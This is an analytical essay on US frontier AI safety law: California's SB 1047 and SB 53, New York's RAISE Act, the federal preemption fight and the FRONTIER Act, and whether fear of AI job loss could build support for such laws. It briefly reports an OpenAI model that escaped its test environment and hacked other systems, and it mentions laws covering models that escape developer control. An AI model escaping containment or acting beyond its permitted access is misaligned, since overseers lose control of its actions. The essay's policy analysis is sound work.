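### California's two bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and companies renting out large computing clusters to check their customers' identities. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington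 think tank, reports that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI warned in a letter that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and so could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones.

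But Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, a year later, though it does even less about small developers. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety plan. An earlier draft would have partly met Newsom's objection by requiring the attorney general to alert the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that provision.

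The industry's objections explain the difference between the two bills better than Newsom's do. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that SB 53 changed significantly at the request of AI developers. A lighter law also had some independent support, since an expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto emphasised transparency. But the report also favoured testing by outside experts. Legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, then removed the requirement before the final vote.

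### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul sent back a draft that crossed out the original text and replaced it almost word for word with SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). After a stalemate, the two sides agreed that she would sign the bill and legislators would rewrite it in 2026.

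The table below compares the four texts. The New York columns come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill as legislators passed it, and *S. 8828*, the text that replaced it. The fine for SB 53 comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as rewritten |
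|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Banned | Not banned | Banned | Not banned |
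| Outside audits | Required | Optional | Not required | Optional |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the model's computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The most important provision removed from New York's bill was the ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would have let the attorney general challenge a release even if the developer had followed its own safety plan. The rewritten law requires a developer to publish a detailed safety plan and follow it, so a company that commits to less in its plan has fewer obligations.

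Some of the softening is visible only in the definitions. The original bill gave developers 72 hours to report the theft of a frontier model that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody had been hurt yet. The rewritten law makes a theft reportable only if it results in death or injury.

The change from training costs to revenue also matters because many developers raise billions from investors before they sell much. A company that had spent $1 billion on training but earned $100 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan under the original bill, but not under the new one.

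Bores and his co-sponsor, state senator Andrew Gounardes, did restore the 72-hour deadline after Hochul proposed California's 15 days. They also secured a new state office to oversee developers, who pay for it. The rewritten law is stricter in a few respects than the bill they first passed. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of at least 100, covers models that escape their developer's control, and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

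Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* says that industry groups that had held fundraisers for Hochul pushed for the changes. The industry would then have influenced the law through donations to a governor seeking re-election, a much older method than the super PAC. But Hochul could also have preferred a text that another large state had already adopted.

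### Did super PACs deter legislators?

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, so it can't explain anything the industry won before then. SB 1047 was vetoed 11 months earlier. According to CSIS, the first version of RAISE required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the version legislators passed in June 2025 did neither.

The timing of SB 53 is more suggestive. California legislators removed its audit requirement between July and September 2025, just as the AI industry was announcing its first super PACs, and fear of those PACs could have contributed. But New York's legislators had dropped the same requirement before these super PACs existed, so ordinary lobbying would be enough to explain California's change.

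The super PACs do not appear to have frightened state legislators in general. No state had a frontier safety law when Leading the Future launched in August 2025. A year later three did, according to a proposal for a federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Illinois legislators passed the third, SB 315, in 2026 while the network was spending millions against Bores. It requires outside audits, a requirement that had failed in both California and New York.

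This is fairly good evidence against a strong deterrent effect, but three successful bills don't show how many others legislators decided not to introduce. The total number of state AI bills wouldn't show this either, because states have introduced hundreds in the past few years on a wide range of topics, and a dozen missing bills on frontier models would barely change the total.

There is no clear public case of a sponsor withdrawing a frontier bill, or a legislator switching their vote, because of a super PAC. Legislators would be reluctant to admit to either, and their statements have mostly been defiant. Gounardes told City & State that legislators had "fought back" against technology and venture capital firms that were trying to write their own safety laws. Bores was bargaining with Hochul for a stronger law only weeks after Leading the Future named him as its first target. He was also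 running for Congress on his opposition to the industry, so he had more to lose by giving in than most legislators would.

A better test would use roll calls on the Illinois bill to compare the votes of members in close primaries with those of retiring members of the same party, as described earlier.

### Cheaper ways to change a law

The industry's largest gains in the states came from two governors. A governor can veto a bill even if it passed by a wide margin, so a company that persuades the governor doesn't need to frighten legislators. Bores's defeat gained the industry little in policy, but Governor Hochul's rewrite of New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum fine by 90% and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models.

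Governors also worry about losing employers. Newsom mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But a company could not escape these laws by moving its head office. RAISE applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so to avoid it a developer would have to stop serving New Yorkers. A warning that engineers will leave may still sway a governor, who would get the blame for lost jobs whether or not the law had caused them.

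Access to federal officials has helped the industry too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was advising President Trump on AI when the White House took up the campaign against state laws. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules. Khan (2026), in a close reading of the proposal also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that Sam Altman met congressional leaders the same week. Such meetings don't prove influence, but few voters who fear AI could get them.

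### Preemption from 2025 to 2026

Weakening state laws one at a time is slow, but a federal law could override all of them at once. Tobacco companies once hoped a state law would do the same to California's local smoking rules. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a huge budget bill that included a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the freeze was in it and would have voted no if she had. Arnold's theory of inattentive voters predicts this method of putting a provision inside a much larger bill.

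The method failed once senators had to vote on the freeze separately. On 1 July they removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to The Washington Post, as cited in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the freeze, voted to remove it when it was clearly going to lose. Supporters then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and gave up in early December.

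Later that month, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot void a state law by itself, so the task force still has to persuade judges. Hochul still signed RAISE on 19 December, and wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

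In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI. According to Biometric Update, the plan would have let states keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, and their power over where companies build AI infrastructure. So even this plan would have spared local limits on data centres, the AI rules that voters have supported most strongly.

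### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in June 2026. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years but impose federal safety duties. They introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

The details below come from two 2026 documents by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions* and the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, and from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

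| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would block | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| When the block ends | After three years | The summary gives no end date |
| Who needs continuous outside assessment | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
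| Fines for breaking the safety rules | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

Both versions are stricter than the state laws in some ways. A developer that broke one rule for 30 days could owe $30 million under the July bill, while New York can fine it at most $1 million for a first violation. The July bill would also make the theft of a model reportable even if nobody was hurt, restoring a rule that Hochul's rewrite had removed. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods.

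This time the group running ads wanted more regulation. Days before the June draft came out, ARI, whose president is Brad Carson of Public First, began running ads in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The July bill blocks a narrower set of state laws than the draft did, so the ads may have had some effect. But the sponsors had published the draft to get comments, and other changes went against ARI's wishes. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

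### The case for one national standard

A developer trains a frontier model once and releases it nationwide, so a state that regulates how companies build the model regulates it for everyone, including people in states that chose different rules. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that also affects foreign policy and national security. Federal agencies can use classified intelligence to judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, which a state finance regulator cannot easily do.

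Separate state laws also favour the largest companies, which can afford lawyers in every state. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The June draft would have removed that duty and concentrated on the largest developers. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also praises the July bill's flexibility. The bill would license independent organisations to judge developers' safety measures, so Congress would not have to write technical standards that would soon be out of date.

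This argument is persuasive for AI law in general but weaker for frontier safety laws, because the states have largely copied one another. A company that reports incidents within New York's 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. New York's law also allows its AI office to accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, provided the state gets a copy. Congress could use the same approach to reduce duplicate paperwork without overriding state laws. But those laws may diverge. A pending Michigan bill would cover some models that cost as little as $5 million to train.

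Opponents reply that preemption would remove rules without replacing them. That was true of the 2025 freeze, which offered no federal safety rules. It is partly true of the June draft, which would have replaced California's requirement to watermark AI-generated images with voluntary standards. It is less true of the July bill, which would impose federal duties to match the state duties it would block.

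But a federal duty is only useful if someone enforces it. Large developers would have up to a year after the bill became law to publish their safety plans, so there could be a long gap if the block on state laws began immediately. The commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will, would appoint the official in charge. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules, which is a safeguard against a passive administration, but they could not strengthen them. Carson objected that the June draft turned the existing minimum into a maximum.

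The July bill shares another weakness with the state laws. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed just three such models, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The bill lets the official in charge raise that threshold but not lower it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

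LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. The July bill moved toward both, and its preemption seems a reasonable concession in exchange for the audits and emergency powers if the sponsors restore the three-year limit. Without that limit, states would be relying on Congress to update the rules, and Congress has spent almost five years on children's online safety.

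### What the companies want

AI companies disagree about regulation. OpenAI supported government licences for powerful models in 2023, then opposed SB 1047 a year later. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in 2025 published a transparency proposal that it said could work at state, federal or international level. Public First, which Anthropic helps fund, and Leading the Future take opposite sides on preemption. By August 2026, however, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for federal legislation.

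They have a newer reason to want one, which is to limit the White House. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, the administration became more worried about frontier models. On 12 June it restricted access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, to US citizens. ARI says the administration now regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". Under the July bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order. They would have to give reasons, and the developer could demand a hearing and later go to court. A company that fears sudden orders might accept quite strict rules to get that protection.

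### The Congress that sits in January

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The bill from Obernolte and Trahan has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July as the latest action. The bill will almost certainly expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

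Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need Trump's signature and enough Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Republicans need Democratic votes for preemption. Each party can therefore block what the other wants most. The obvious bargain is the one Obernolte and Trahan proposed, preemption in exchange for audits and enforcement. Smith expects the mix of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard could follow.

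Delay in Congress usually helps technology companies. On AI safety, it leaves states free to keep passing laws, which may make the industry more willing to compromise, as the threat of a ballot measure did in California in 2018. Suppose each state law costs a developer $20 million a year and a strict federal law would cost $100 million. A developer facing three state laws pays $60 million and prefers to wait, but at six it pays $120 million and should support the federal law. If the new state laws merely copy the old ones, though, each might add only $2 million, and the developer could wait much longer.

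## Would fear of job loss produce AI safety laws?

Fear of losing a job is more personal than fear of an AI accident, so it could supply the votes that AI safety laws lack. But testing a model for dangerous abilities does not save anyone's job, so frightened workers may demand something else.

### Jobs in late 2026

Goldman Sachs economists count 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. The count covers only layoffs that companies announced and blamed on AI, so it misses teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway, since investors would probably rather hear about AI than weak sales. The monthly figures vary widely. The outplacement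 firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October.

A much larger estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining. They calculate that the country has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the two groups' explanation that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". AI may be only part of the cause, because interest rates have also risen and many companies overhired during the pandemic.

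Unemployment fell to just 4.0% in November because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million in a year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). A graduate who gives up looking for work does not count as unemployed. Goldman expects little firing or hiring through 2027 and larger effects from AI in later years (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). If Goldman is right, job losses would become much more visible around the 2028 presidential election.

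### Why fear runs ahead of the figures

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If those beliefs were accurate, more than 30 million people would lose their jobs. But it found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI. Workers' estimates are usually closer. In 2024 they put their chance of losing a job for any reason within a year at 13%, and the actual rate was about 16%.

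Hartley and colleagues think people learn what AI can do by using it. A programmer can watch AI write code long before an employer lays anyone off. Workers who use AI on the job put their risk of job loss at 25%, compared with 18% for those who don't, and fear is 3.2 points higher for each extra ten hours of use a week. Fear is lower among people who use AI mainly to draft text. Workers also hear warnings from AI developers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

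Workers' estimates vary widely around the 20% average. About half of those who don't use AI on the job put their risk below 5%, while one in ten of those who do puts it above 50%. That frightened minority may matter more in elections than the average does, since a few per cent of voters can be enough to change a legislator's choice.

### How economic shocks have moved votes

The best-studied comparison is job loss from Chinese import competition. Economists including David Autor estimate that this competition eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, 2020) compared local areas whose industries faced different amounts of it. The paper used the growth of China's exports to other rich countries to separate the effects of China's rise from purely American causes. The harder-hit areas became more likely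 to elect Republicans to Congress and moved towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections. But the same kind of job loss produced opposite political demands in different places, with majority-white counties tending towards conservative Republicans and other counties towards liberal Democrats.

Robots seem to have had similar effects. Frey, Berger and Chen found that Trump did better in 2016 in areas that had adopted more of them, and that he would have lost if robot use had not grown in several key states (summarised in IFOW's *Political machinery*). Autor and colleagues calculated that Trump would also have lost if Chinese imports had grown more slowly. Both claims can be true, because fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the election. PRI (2022) describes a study of Europe in which workers more exposed to robots were less satisfied with government and democracy,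 which can lead them to radical parties of the left or right.

Automation can also discourage people from voting. Turnout fell in US counties more exposed to industrial robots but not in those more exposed to imports, apparently because people doubted that government could do much about automation.

None of this produced much regulation of machines. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) note in *Why Populists Neglect Automation* that voters responded to both shocks by demanding less trade rather than more help for the unemployed. They argue that economic nationalists are reluctant to restrict industries in which their country leads. AI is such an industry, and its companies constantly warn about losing to China.

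The harm from AI may also provoke less political reaction than the harm from imports did. When a factory closes, its workers live near one another and know whom to blame. The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs are spread across the country, and many of the people who would have held them do not know that the jobs might have existed.

### What people want after a warning about jobs

Survey experiments can test more directly what fear of AI makes people demand. In the largest, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement from an invented politician who predicted that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one, or nothing.

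| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share mentioning job losses | Change in willingness to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | None detectable |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3 points |

Among people who read nothing, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share, but it raised support for regulating technology companies only slightly. The optimistic statement raised that support by about as much, so reading anything about AI seems to have had as much effect as being frightened by it. The researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy views. About 43% of participants said they would sign one of the petitions, but only roughly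 3% did.

People may respond more strongly to a threat to their own work. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) in which workers watched a video of an AI model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The video affected their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This experiment is the best experimental evidence that fear of job loss could help regulation, and it fits the finding that people who use AI most at work fear it most. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told US workers how likely their occupations were to disappear, and this did affect the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred. The results on redistribution may differ because the two experiments gave people different kinds of information.

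General forecasts of job loss seem to have little effect. In March 2024 Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults and told some of them that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts slightly raised worry about jobs but left support for retraining, a basic income and limits on automation essentially unchanged, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Only the 2060 date had a significant effect on worry by itself, perhaps because people found the earlier dates hard to believe. People might find those dates more believable now.

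A more basic limitation of the experiments is that "regulation" can mean a tax on robots, a limit on firing or a test for biological weapons risk, and someone worried about work may support only the first two. Advocates for safety laws have started to test whether worry about jobs can build support for those laws. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while human extinction had the least. The paper argues that campaigns about everyday harms would create demand for laws against the larger risks. But the test compared the appeal of messages, and a message about jobs could just as easily create demand for laws about jobs.

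The closest evidence on safety laws themselves comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, then describing a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then mentioning catastrophe. Liberals and conservatives who heard this sequence accepted federal testing, incident reports and a way to shut AI down in a crisis.

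The jobs argument was probably not what persuaded them. People in the first round supported the same policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and the incident added in the second round made catastrophic risk believable to conservatives. The groups were small, and nobody argued the other side as effectively as an industry campaign would. A better experiment would give a randomly chosen group a message about jobs, then ask everyone about safety testing and layoff rules separately.

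### Where the fear could go

Fear of job loss could strengthen support for regulating AI in general, lead to separate demands about work, or become part of older disputes over trade and immigration. Members of Congress and state legislators have already introduced bills of each kind.

| Outcome | Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of AI in general | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | Require developers to put the most advanced models through a federal testing programme |
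| Separate demands about work | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Warner and Hawley, 2025) | Make large employers and federal agencies report jobs lost to AI |
| Separate demands about work | California's SB 7 (vetoed in 2025) | Stop employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers |
| Disputes over trade | Keep Call Centers in America Act (Gallego and Justice, 2025) | Penalise companies that move call centres abroad, and let customers ask for a person in the United States instead of an AI |
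| Disputes over trade | HIRE Act (Moreno, 2025) | Tax payments to foreign workers and firms for outsourced services at 25% |

The testing bill shows how one law could combine the two causes. The dangers it lists include both the erosion of healthy labour markets and loss of control over AI. A senator could vote for it out of concern for workers, and developers would still have to submit their models for testing.

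People who fear losing their jobs seem more likely to demand labor policies than AI safety laws, because labor policies offer them something they can use. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in care, education and public services. None of these measures would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

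Laws that protect jobs may also be harder to pass than safety laws. A safety law binds a few developers, while a law on layoffs or workplace software binds employers in every industry, giving them all reason to oppose it. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's safety law, SB 53. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, a workplace software bill sponsored by the state's union federation, because he considered it too broad. Fear of job loss could therefore help safety laws indirectly if politicians want to act on AI and find that a safety law meets less opposition. But they could also respond with a retraining grant, which meets even less.

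The call-centre bill shows how easily AI can become part of an argument about trade. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues found that candidates won less support by promising to protect workers from technology than from offshoring. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,500 Americans read about 1,000 layoffs caused by automation, offshoring or bankruptcy. Both automation and offshoring increased demand for politicians to intervene, but only offshoring increased demand for authoritarian leaders. Politicians who want to use anger over lost jobs therefore have a reason to blame foreigners, even when software replaced the workers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled foreign workers, many of whom work in technology.

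### Who would organise it?

Unions could help frightened workers overcome Olson's collective action problem, since they already have members, staff and money. They spend heavily on elections, mostly to help Democrats, so they could oppose the AI industry by giving AI a higher priority, without setting up a new fund. But only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and the people AI seems to be affecting most are among the least likely to be members. Graduates who can't find a job, for example, have no workplace to organise.

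Unions with members in threatened jobs have often found contracts more useful than laws. Screenwriters and actors won limits on AI use after their 2023 strikes, and dockworkers won limits on port automation in a contract agreed in January 2025. Because a contract protects the members who pay for the campaign, it avoids much of Olson's problem, but it does nothing for the public.

Some unions have also supported safety laws. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, joined AI safety groups in opposing the 2025 attempt to freeze state AI laws. Unions and safety groups can easily stay allied while both want to stop preemption, since without it states could pass both safety and workplace laws. Unions would have much less reason to care about a federal bill that replaced only state safety laws with federal ones.

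Unions and AI safety groups also have reasons to quarrel. Building trades unions generally support data centres. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend, so a pause on AI development could immediately reduce work for these unions' members. Unions may also distrust a safety movement that takes money from Anthropic, whose products could replace their members. The Nebraska Senate race shows how far the two sides' priorities can diverge. Public First supported Pete Ricketts, whose opponent in November, Dan Osborn, was a mechanic who had led a strike at a Kellogg's factory in 2021.

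Republican populists are the other likely organisers. Josh Hawley of Missouri sponsored the bills on AI testing and job reports, each with a Democrat. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, joined AI researchers in October 2025 in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Such Republicans matter out of proportion to their numbers, because Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the new Senate.

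The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing work to AI, compared with 50% of employed Democrats. Hawley has shown that a populist Republican can blame AI companies for lost jobs, but most Republicans would probably find it easier to blame immigration or China, explanations that fit their party better.

### What the industry could offer

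AI companies can support measures to address job loss at little expense to themselves. A law requiring employers to report layoffs would burden banks and retailers far more than a developer with a few thousand staff, and taxpayers might fund retraining. Two dozen large companies and philanthropies backed the June 2026 launch of RAISE US, a group unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for a centre to train teachers to use AI.

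These programmes may do good, and the companies may sincerely want them. They also respond to people's worries while leaving developers free to build what they like. The pay guarantee in Proposition 22 did something similar for Uber and its allies.

Reassurance alone is less promising. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific evidence on automation's likely effects, and their worries fell. But the evidence moved their policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI's benefits for health and the economy, and its focus groups did not believe many of the claims. Information from a company that profits from AI would probably persuade even fewer people.

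If job losses made AI an issue that decides votes, the House member in the earlier example would lose 1,800 votes by siding with the industry and 600 by opposing it, so she should support a strict safety bill. The industry could accept a mild federal law instead.

Suppose the industry backs a weaker bill that requires developers to publish safety plans and funds retraining. She can vote for that, tell worried voters that she acted, and quietly help stop the strict bill. If only a quarter of the 1,800 find out and desert her, she loses 450 votes, and siding with the industry becomes the better choice. A union that informed half of them would raise her loss to 900 and make the strict bill the safer vote again. But the union would have to care enough about safety testing to spend its members' money on it even after Congress had funded retraining.
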